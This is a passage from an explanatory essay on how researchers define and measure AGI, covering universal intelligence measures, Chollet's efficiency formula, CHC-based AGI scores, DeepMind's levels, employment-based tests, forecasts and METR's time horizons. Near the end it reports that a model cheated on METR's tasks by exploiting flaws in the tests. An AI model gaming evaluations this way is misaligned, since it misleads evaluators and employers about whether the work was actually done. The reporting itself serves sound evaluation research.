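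### Attempts at a usable test

Building a test from the formula requires replacing K with something computable. One candidate is a measure by Leonid Levin that counts a program's running time as well as its length, so that the search for the shortest program can stop. José Hernández-Orallo had already used it in the C-Test, a set of letter sequences graded by complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The sequence c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14 and continues with d. Each question has one answer that is clearly simpler than the alternatives, which makes the test less sensitive to the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter report that the C-Test gave intuitively reasonable results with people, but criticise it because the test-taker only watches a sequence and never acts on anything.

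Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe set out to correct this in 2010 with the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, in which the subject interacts with environments. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011), from the same research project, explains that the test should converge quickly on the subject's level and give a better estimate the longer it runs. The test is meant to cover apes, people and machines, and an ape may lose interest in minutes while a program can play a million rounds. To converge quickly, a test has to adjust its difficulty, like a computerised exam that follows a right answer with a harder question. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) then used prototypes to compare AI algorithms with humans.

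In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built their own test. They note that building one is not straightforward because the measure is "only asymptotically computable". A tester can keep improving the estimate without ever knowing how far it is from the true value.

All such tests use a finite sample of environments, which must be written in some language, so each test gives a score on a particular task distribution, as any benchmark does. The tasks are unusual because they come from short programs rather than human life. This makes them hard to accuse of cultural bias, but it also leaves open whether a machine that does well on them could plan a household's week.

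### Chollet's alternative

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, kept the mathematics of program length but used it to measure something else. He argued that developers can give a program skill at any known task by building in the solution or supplying enough training data. His example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found, within days, reliable ways to beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

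For Chollet, skill is what intelligence produces, and intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the measure averages this over a chosen range of tasks, which he calls the scope, with a weight for the value of each task.

Priors are what the system knows about the task before practice. Chollet measures them by how much having the system shortens the description of the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing to this measure. Experience is the relevant information from practice that is new to the system when it arrives. A slow learner may need the same information several times, and each repetition counts as experience.

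Generalisation difficulty measures how far the real task goes beyond the practice cases. Suppose a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line has the label "false" and the point 0.15 the label "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if greater than zero". If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", the rule fails, whereas a longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the full solution that is still missing when one has the shortest solution to the practice cases and the initial system. (Chollet's verbal definition has this the wrong way round, as the share explained, but his formula is clear.)

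In this example with invented figures, the shortest adequate solution to a task is 100 bits long, all three systems reach the same skill, and skill and task value are both set to 1.

| | Fast learner | Slow learner | Ready-made program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Experience | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Contribution to intelligence | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

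Both learners start with 20 of the 100 bits. The fast one learns the other 80 from 80 bits of practice, while the slow one misses or forgets so much that it needs 180. The ready-made program does the job as well as the others, but its contribution is zero because it contains the solution from the start and has nothing to generalise.

Legg and Hutter would give all three systems the same credit for their final performance and would penalize the slow learner only for the reward it lost while learning. They say they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table of stored answers. They argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. A customer who wants expenses forms filled in will agree with them, but someone who doesn't know what work the machine will have to do next year has more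 reason to care about Chollet's ratio.

*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines its own measure of efficiency, the useful structure a system gains per unit of energy dissipated. It notes that a system that has stopped learning has zero efficiency at that moment but not zero intelligence, because it keeps what it has learned. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, praises his definition but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills.

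### Why Chollet keeps to human tasks

Chollet rejects universal intelligence as a goal and calls a human frame of reference "necessary". He compares intelligence with physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and climbing, so fitness is general in a sense, but no human body can cope with the surface of Venus. He argues that human thinking is specialised in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but much worse at finding the longest one. They handle shapes in two dimensions easily, in three with more trouble, and in four hardly at all.

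He therefore defines generality as the ability to handle new tasks across the range of human experience. A fair comparison with people also requires similar priors, so he proposes tests that assume only what developmental psychologists think humans are born with, including a grasp of objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. The tests must avoid language and other acquired knowledge, and neither the system nor its developers may know the tasks in advance.

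This is a large concession, because "general" now means general for humans. Chollet also acknowledges that the value of each task is subjective, so the company and the family could still disagree. His formula changes what one measures over a list of human tasks, but somebody still has to supply the list. The concession is probably right, though, because people have reasons to care about human tasks and no comparable reason to care which environments are short to describe on a particular machine.

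Chollet's theory also depends on the unit of analysis. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program, Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineer, not the program. But if the engineer counts as part of the system, the system has generalised. He adds that markets, companies and science as an institution fit common definitions of intelligence, and that people don't call them intelligent because they aren't enough like humans.

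### The formulas as engineering targets

People other than its author must be able to check whether an engineering target has been met. They can't do this with Υ in its original form, because nobody can compute it and its ranking of agents changes with the reference machine. A tester can make the result checkable by fixing the reference machine, limiting the running time and sampling the environments. But the test still has no threshold for human-level intelligence unless people take it too. Nobody has shown that success in such environments carries over to tasks people want done, so an engineer might meet the target and still have built little of use. Υ is more useful to theorists, who can use it to compare simple agents and to ask what an ideal agent would do.

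Chollet's formula also relies on shortest programs, so it too cannot be computed and its values shift with the reference machine. He offers it as a guide for designing benchmarks and does not claim that it is the one true definition. His benchmarks are the ARC-AGI puzzles, and Aguilera Briones sees a risk that a test built so tightly around one class of abstract puzzle measures aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. *A Matter of Time* (2026) objects that the tasks come ready-made, whereas an animal has to work out what its problems are while staying alive. It proposes multiplying learning efficiency by a measure of how well the system keeps itself going.

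Much of the theory can still be stated in a form that others can check. A developer could claim, for example, that after ten practice rounds on each of 200 unseen tasks, a machine passes as many as the median adult. This claim specifies the tasks, the baseline, the pass mark and the practice allowed, and because the tasks are unseen, developers cannot prepare for those particular ones.

ARC-AGI-3 does not control for priors, which are the hardest part to measure in current models. Chollet wrote that testers should not use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. Language models are trained on a large part of the internet, so a strict reading of his rule excludes every model that ARC Prize has scored on ARC-AGI-3. Testers have to drop the rule to test these models at all. They can then measure how well a model solves puzzles it has not seen, but not how much of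 that ability comes from its training data.

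## Defining AGI by the range of human mental abilities

Chollet's formula measures how efficiently a system learns human tasks, but someone still has to choose the tasks. Psychologists have been writing and sorting tests of human mental abilities for over a century, and some AI researchers now take their list of tasks from this work. On this approach, a machine counts as an AGI if it has the full range of human mental abilities at a human level. Humans are the only known example of general intelligence, so a machine that matches every human ability is unlikely to lack anything that general intelligence requires.

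### How psychologists infer abilities from test scores

Psychologists can't observe an ability such as reasoning directly, so they infer it from how people's scores on different tests vary together. Suppose 1,000 people take tests of vocabulary, historical facts, number series and shape puzzles. Those who know more words tend to know more history, and those who are good at number series tend to be good at shape puzzles. The link between vocabulary and shape puzzles is weaker. Psychologists would use factor analysis, a statistical method for finding clusters of related scores, to explain most of the variation by two abilities, knowledge and reasoning.

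Even the weaker correlations between tests are positive, so people who do well on one test tend to do at least slightly better than average on all the others. This pattern, known as the positive manifold, appears across many kinds of mental tests. Psychologists represent it with a single general factor, g.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, combines the results of many such analyses. It puts g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

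### From intelligence tests to an AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) uses CHC theory to define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its co-authors include Kevin McGrew, who has written much of the recent work on CHC theory, and Gary Marcus. This is presumably the definition that Forrester accused Marcus of abandoning.

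Hendrycks and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten domains and give each a maximum of 10 points, so that a score of 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a manual, writing an essay | 6 | 10 |
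| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Finding the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reordering a list held in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spotting what is wrong in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
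| Speed | Reading or reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Researchers call GPT-5's profile jagged because it mixes very strong and very weak abilities. It gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. The table understates the strongest abilities, because even a model that knows far more than any person gets at most 10 points for general knowledge.

In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. The 57% probably understates what current models can do. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for adapting to a rule that changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this ability to ARC-AGI-3, on which Astra has since scored at least 62.7%. But adaptation is worth only one point, and nobody can work out Astra's total from results on other benchmarks.

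Other people can apply the definition, because many of its tests come with pass marks. Some parts, such as proofreading or imitating an accent, depend more on the grader's judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to reach somewhat different totals.

The human baseline varies from test to test. In science, a model can earn its points with top grades in American secondary school Advanced Placement exams, which puts it in roughly the top fifth of candidates. In Raven's matrices, which involve finding the missing piece of a pattern, a model must reach the 90th percentile of a human population for full marks and the median for half marks, and it gets nothing below that. On two benchmarks that test understanding of what other people believe, the pass marks are published human scores of 87.5% and 85.4%.

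The matrices alone would therefore keep nine in ten people from scoring 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the full score describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain, not just someone with a degree. That is a reasonable target, but well above what "a well-educated adult" suggests.

### How the total depends on the averaging

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power is limited by its weakest parts. Adding up points doesn't fit this comparison, because a model can make up for a missing ability with points from others. They acknowledge that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia because it cannot store memories. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

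A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, penalizes a missing ability much more. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because its score for memory storage is zero. GPT-4's is also zero, so by this measure OpenAI made no progress between the two models. If GPT-5 gained just three points for memory storage, its total would rise from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean would rise to about 54%.

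Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise based on a family of averages with an adjustable setting, p. For two scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average (p = 1) is 50, the geometric mean (p = 0) is 30, and the harmonic mean (p = −1), which is stricter still, is 18. As p falls further, the result approaches the lower score, 10. Fourati averages the results for every p from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

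Fourati gives GPT-5's geometric mean as 16%, which depends on his replacing zero scores with one millionth. With one thousandth it would be about 31%, with one billionth about 8%, and with no replacement zero. His overall measure is much less sensitive to this choice, since GPT-5 would still score about 22% with no replacement. The range of p matters much more. If he averaged from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1, GPT-5 would score about 46%.

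Fourati supports the measure by noting that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model. This is weak evidence because the 24% and the puzzle results measure different things, and on an easier benchmark GPT-5's result might have been close to 57%.

The grouping of abilities also affects the total. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics all depend heavily on schooling, and GPT-5 earns 29 of its 57 points in these three of the ten domains. Merging them into one domain and weighting the resulting eight equally would give GPT-5 a score of 47% and GPT-4 a score of 19%.

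However, whichever average or grouping the tester uses, a system scores 100% only if it gets full marks in every domain. Hendrycks and colleagues have therefore defined an endpoint that doesn't depend on the weights, much like the rule that a machine must at least equal the adult on every task, but they have not defined a distance to it. Mark Chen of OpenAI said that the company had covered 80% of the way to AGI, but such a figure requires a method of averaging as well as a definition of AGI.

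### Whether notes and search tools count as memory

GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage depends on the test conditions. In one test, the examiner shows the model several faces with names, gives it 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks for the names in a new session with external tools switched off.

In everyday use, people get around the model's poor memory by putting a large amount of material into its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, or by connecting it to a search tool that finds relevant documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call both "capability contortions", meaning that the model uses a strength in one area to compensate for a weakness in another. They argue that long contexts require a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fail when a task needs material accumulated over weeks; and that a search tool can look up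 facts but doesn't learn from experience. They would prefer a memory module that keeps adjusting the model itself.

Hendrycks and colleagues' ban on tools is fair in one respect, since people who take a memory test can't use their notes either. But the complaints about cost and scale concern how well current workarounds perform, which a tester could check by leaving the tools on. If a system with a file of notes reliably recalled last month's conversations, these complaints would no longer apply. The only objection left would be that the memory was in the wrong place, which raises the question of whether a notebook can be part of the thinker. Hendrycks and colleagues also make an exception to the ban by allowing search tools in the test of current affairs.

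In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. They want to know how well it keeps track of information over time, regardless of how it does so. They acknowledge that a model then seems to become more intelligent when someone builds a better harness for it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also acknowledge that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching if the system can look up the answers. Under their proposal, the designer of each test chooses the tools, but human participants must get the same ones.

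The same product could therefore score zero for memory under one set of rules and do well under the other. A developer looking for the model's weaknesses has good reason to test it without tools, but a customer will want to know what the product can do with them.

### Whether human categories fit machines

CHC theory describes how people differ from one another, and a structure found in those differences need not exist in machines. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that the same score may not mean the same thing for a language model as for a person, because psychologists calibrated their tests on people. It also argues that the categories of ability may be wrong for machines, because they reflect regularities in creatures with bodies and social lives.

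A person who does well on Raven's matrices will probably reason well about other unfamiliar problems, because these abilities are correlated in people. But a developer could train a model on millions of similar puzzles, and its score would then be weak evidence of how well it reasons about other problems.

Much of the direct evidence for a mismatch comes from personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Dorner and colleagues gave three language models a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, and their answers did not form the five clusters that human answers do. Standard checks of the test's internal consistency could still miss these problems.

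These results don't carry over directly to tests of ability. A model describes itself when it answers a personality questionnaire, whereas a calculus problem has a right answer regardless of the model's inner structure. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) also warns that poor results may reflect an unsuitable method. When researchers inferred models' values from freely written text instead of from fixed answers, they largely recovered the structure of values found in people.

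Hendrycks and colleagues concede that correlations found in people need not hold for AI, so they give reasoning the same weight as every other domain, even though reasoning tests predict people's other results especially well. They use CHC theory as a checklist of things people can do, and test each item separately. The checklist can be useful even if machines' scores on its items aren't correlated. For example, a model that can't remember a conversation from the day before lacks an ability that people have, whether or not models with better memory also reason better.

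The reply succeeds, but it makes testing much harder. Psychologists can estimate a person's ability from a small sample of puzzles because performance on those puzzles predicts performance on others. If this doesn't hold for machines, a tester needs a far wider variety of tasks to support the same conclusion. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by treating most benchmark scores as necessary but not sufficient, and recommending that testers rephrase the questions or use similar new ones.

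Models' abilities tend to rise together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and others, which found that many of these abilities correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in training. But this correlation could mean only that larger training runs improve most abilities at once. It doesn't show that mach
abilities divide into the same ten groups as human abilities do.

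### DeepMind's levels of AGI

Researchers at DeepMind had earlier proposed a scale that doesn't rely on a theory of human intelligence. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine existing definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, and should consider both the range of its abilities and their level. It should require mental tasks, including learning new skills, but not physical ones. A system should qualify by showing that it can do the tasks, even if it hasn't been deployed. The tasks should be ones people value in the real world, and the definition should set out stages of progress toward AGI instead of a single endpoint.

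They combined two of these principles in a grid. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks. The other axis has five levels of performance, plus a level zero for systems without AI.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | At least that of an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
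| 2. Competent | At least the median of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Morris and colleagues made these classifications in September 2023, and think that level 2 best matches what most people mean by AGI.

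"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so the tester would compare a system's written English only with that of people fluent in English. The comparison group changes with every task. A system might have to equal the median translator, the median programmer and the median tax adviser, even though hardly anyone could do all three jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly avoid a standard that combines many people's skills. In this respect, level 2 is a higher standard than a score of 100% on their tests.

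In another respect it is less strict, because a level 2 system has to reach the median on only "most" tasks. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks or say how many count as most. They expect the necessary share to be very high but below 100%, since people are also uneven and still count as generally intelligent. They also suggest that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. Toby Walsh argues in this way when he says he is confident that people would find things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. But if an AGI may fail some tasks, a few such failures cannot show that a system is not one.

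Two testers could therefore place the same model at different levels without either making a mistake. Morris and colleagues accept that models can't be clearly classified until there is a standard benchmark, which they want testers to keep extending with new tasks. They also warn that researchers would have to check whether psychological tests suit machines before including them in the benchmark.

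### Profiles instead of a score

In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues filled part of this gap with a list of ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generating output, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list draws on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, so it depends less than CHC theory on differences between healthy people's test scores. The faculties are still human ones, and Burnell and colleagues think some may turn out not to matter for machines.

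They propose testing a system on many unpublished tasks for each faculty, giving the same tasks to a large sample of people, and reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. This group is broader than the skilled adults of the earlier scale, and it is fixed, so a claim based on it would be easier to check. Response speed is not one of the ten faculties, but they recommend measuring it throughout.

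A profile avoids the problem of averaging, but calling a system human-level still requires a rule for interpreting the profile. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the sample. This is true for each faculty separately, but not for all ten together. A system exactly at the median on every faculty equals or beats a person on all ten only if that person is at or below the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, fewer than one person in 1,000 would be. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, about one in eleven would be.

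By the same calculation, only about one person in eleven would be *above* the median on all ten, so few people would pass this test of human-level intelligence. A system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would have a combination of abilities that perhaps no human has. The newsletter Import AI (2026) suggests that a machine that fully outperformed people across DeepMind's list might already be a superintelligence.

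Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with three hypothetical systems. They could not yet apply it properly to real ones because, in their view, existing benchmarks leave large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. To help fill these gaps, DeepMind started a public competition to design new tests. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the competition in a blog post also called *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

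Even a complete profile would not show how well a system does a particular job. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding to struggle when dealing with people, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate these links. They advise anyone who wants to use a system for a specific job to test it on that job.

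## Defining AGI by the work people are paid for

Burnell and colleagues' advice to test a system on the job it will do resembles an older proposal to use jobs as the test of human-level AI. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". A machine passes if it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and researchers can measure progress by the share of those jobs that machines do acceptably. Nilsson wanted developers to build systems that could learn many jobs, as new employees do, rather than write a separate program for each job.

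Mark Gubrud, who first used the term AGI in 1997, defined it partly by the work a system could do. His definition, as quoted by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, covers systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Surveys of AI researchers use the term "high-level machine intelligence" for the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

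These standards differ in strictness. Suppose a machine does every job slightly worse than people do, at a tenth of the cost. It passes Nilsson's test if employers find the results acceptable, but it fails OpenAI's because it does not outperform people. The survey's standard is stricter still, because a machine fails if people do even one task better or more cheaply.

### Why jobs make an attractive test

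Defining AGI by paid work provides much of what a claim of human-level intelligence has to specify. The tasks are the ones people are paid to do, with weights based on pay rather than chosen by an AI developer, and the human baseline is the people who now hold those jobs. Employers already have to decide what work is good enough, and they care what it costs. This definition also avoids the argument over whether a file of notes counts as memory, because a client who wants accurate accounts doesn't mind where the accountant keeps the figures.

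Governments have practical reasons to prefer such a test. A finance ministry that depends on income tax needs to know which jobs machines can do, and it can't learn that from a model's percentile on Raven's matrices. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, recommends that governments decide in advance which observable events would make them revise their plans. Its examples include an AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research. Officials could look for both without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

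Work can also expose weaknesses that an exam misses, because it goes on for months and presents problems that no examiner planned. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests indiscriminately, and lost $62,000 in the first four months. Such evidence is useful, but this case lacks a human baseline. Nobody ran the same shop with a person in charge, and new shops often lose money under human managers too.

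The test is easiest to observe when machines hold the jobs. But whether machines are employed depends on laws, customers and trade unions as well as on what the machines can do. If the law requires a human auditor, a machine that audits perfectly will hold no auditing jobs. This is why Aguilera Briones could not judge the economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing labour. OpenAI's charter and the surveys avoid the problem by referring to what machines could do, whether or not anyone employs them. A tester then has to measure ability outside the job, and must again choose tasks, a pass mark and a budget.

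### What happens when wages set the weights

Pay is an awkward way to weight work because it changes when machines take over the work. Suppose a country spends $60 billion a year on bookkeeping, $40 billion on nursing, and nothing on other work. A new machine does the bookkeeping better than people, at a tenth of the price. At the old wages, it outperforms humans at 60% of economically valuable work, which counts as "most." Once every firm has bought the machine, the country spends only $6 billion on bookkeeping. If spending on nursing stays at $40 billion, bookkeeping is now only 13% of the valuable work, so the machine no longer counts as an AGI even though its abilities haven't changed.

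One remedy is to fix the weights at the wages of a particular year. The definition then stops changing, but the economy it describes gradually disappears. In 1800 most Americans worked on farms, and tractors and harvesters now do most of what they did. By the weights of 1800, machines outperform people at most work. OpenAI's charter excludes a tractor that needs a driver, because it requires systems to be "highly autonomous", but it doesn't specify which year's work should count.

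The tasks that make up a job also change. After banks installed cash machines, tellers spent less time counting out notes and more time advising customers. A tester could therefore correctly conclude that a cash machine does much of a teller's job or very little of it, depending on whether the tester used the old job description or the new one.

Wages also depend on how scarce a skill is and how well its owners can bargain, and these factors are only loosely related to how much intelligence the work requires. Planning a household, as in the earlier example, has a weight of zero when the family does it and a positive weight when the family hires a housekeeper to do it. Employers pay little extra for abilities that almost everyone has, such as noticing that a customer is upset, so a machine could lack many of these abilities and still do most of the work by value.

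"Most" in the charter is also ambiguous, because it could refer to a share of wages or a share of workers. Suppose programmers, lawyers and other well-paid office workers make up 20% of a workforce and earn 55% of its wages. A machine that outperforms all of them would outperform humans at most of the work measured by wages, but only a fifth of it measured by headcount.

Another difficulty is that a salary goes to one person for a result that many people and instruments helped to produce. On Hutchins's ship, the plotter depends on other sailors' bearings and on the surveyors' chart. If a machine replaces the plotter and the fixes remain accurate, the machine passes the employment test for the plotter's job, but it may do the job well only because the crew still checks the bearings and catches its errors. A machine could also do badly because the navy designed the procedure around human hands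 and eyes. Machines that could each fill one position on the ship would not necessarily make a good crew.

### How the wording changes the forecast

In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others about the "full automation of labour", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. That forecast did not reach a 50% chance until 2116.

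The 69-year gap is hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so. Sarma and colleagues, whose text was largely drafted by language models and then checked by people, attribute the later date to the time needed to deploy machines across the economy. But respondents were told in both cases to consider feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the difference. One possible reason is that they first asked the second group about particular jobs, including the one respondents expected machines to take over last. Thinking about a specific job, such as a surgeon's, may make a researcher more cautious than being asked about "tasks".

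Even with a single definition, the form of the question can change the forecast. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the probability that a milestone would arrive within a given number of years, and others for the year by which it would reach a given probability. According to Sarma and colleagues, such framing effects can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years. A year of progress in AI had a similar effect on the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence, which moved 13 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The date for full automation moved 48 years closer.

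The dates are also midpoints of very wide ranges. The forecast that gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047 also gave it a 10% chance by 2027, as Aguilera Briones notes. Someone preparing for the risk of early arrival might care more about the 10% figure.

Other forecasters have defined AGI differently. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has two questions about AGI. The dates below are its forecasts as of July 2026.

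| Forecasters | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | For any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
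| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a Turing test, a test of common-sense language, a school mathematics exam and a difficult Atari game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and exams in many subjects, solves programming problems and assembles a model car | October 2032 |

The institute's date is conditional, so it is earlier than the experts' overall forecast. Their median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, and it reaches 50% some years later. The calculation is approximate because the two medians may come from different experts.

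Neither Metaculus question refers to jobs. A system could satisfy both and still be a poor employee, which helps explain why their dates are so much earlier than the others. The second question also requires a system to assemble a model car, so a purely digital system could do most office work without satisfying it.

Wording does not explain every difference in the table. The institute's definition leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to meet than "every task", yet its date is slightly later than the researchers' 2047. The definition also uses a higher human baseline, and the institute asked different people more than two years later, so comparing the dates cannot separate these effects. The two questions from 2023 allow a much cleaner comparison. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions cause some of the disagreement about AGI, but that people with similar training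 still reach very different forecasts from the same data.

### Measuring ability in hours of work

METR's "time horizon" measures something between a benchmark score and success in a job. It is the length of task that a model completes with a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They collected tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a few seconds to many hours, and timed or estimated how long skilled people needed for each. They then ran models on the tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results, showing how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

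The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a reliability threshold of 50%, and of 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply that b is about 0.58, and the rest of the curve follows.

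| Time a skilled person needs | Claude Opus 4.5's chance of success on the curve |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

The model therefore fails half of the tasks at the headline length of nearly five hours. An employer who needs it to succeed four times in five would have to limit it to tasks of less than half an hour. At 99% reliability, the same curve gives a task length of about seven seconds. That figure extrapolates far beyond the two points used to draw the curve, but it shows how much a claim about "five hours of work" depends on the reliability threshold.

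A model with a five-hour horizon also can't necessarily do any five hours of someone's working day. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a way of scoring the result, while much paid work involves finding out what a client wants or waiting for a colleague's answer. METR also timed people who had the right skills but did not know the particular project. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that counts as several hours long can therefore take an employee half an hour, because the employee has learned how the organisation works.

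Newer models exceed the range that the method can measure reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR wrote in May 2026 that its current tasks do not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. It could therefore say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

Cheating also made horizons hard to measure. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it obtained a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. METR called none of the three figures robust. If a model passes by exploiting a flaw in the test, counting the run as a success lengthens the horizon and counting it as a failure shortens it. An employer would presumably count it as a failure, since the work is not done. But the model might have been able to do the task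 properly, so the lowest figure may understate its ability.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For about seven years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract in which valuable rights depended on whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received licences to its technology. The agreement became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the agreement defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which is almost the same wording as in OpenAI's charter.

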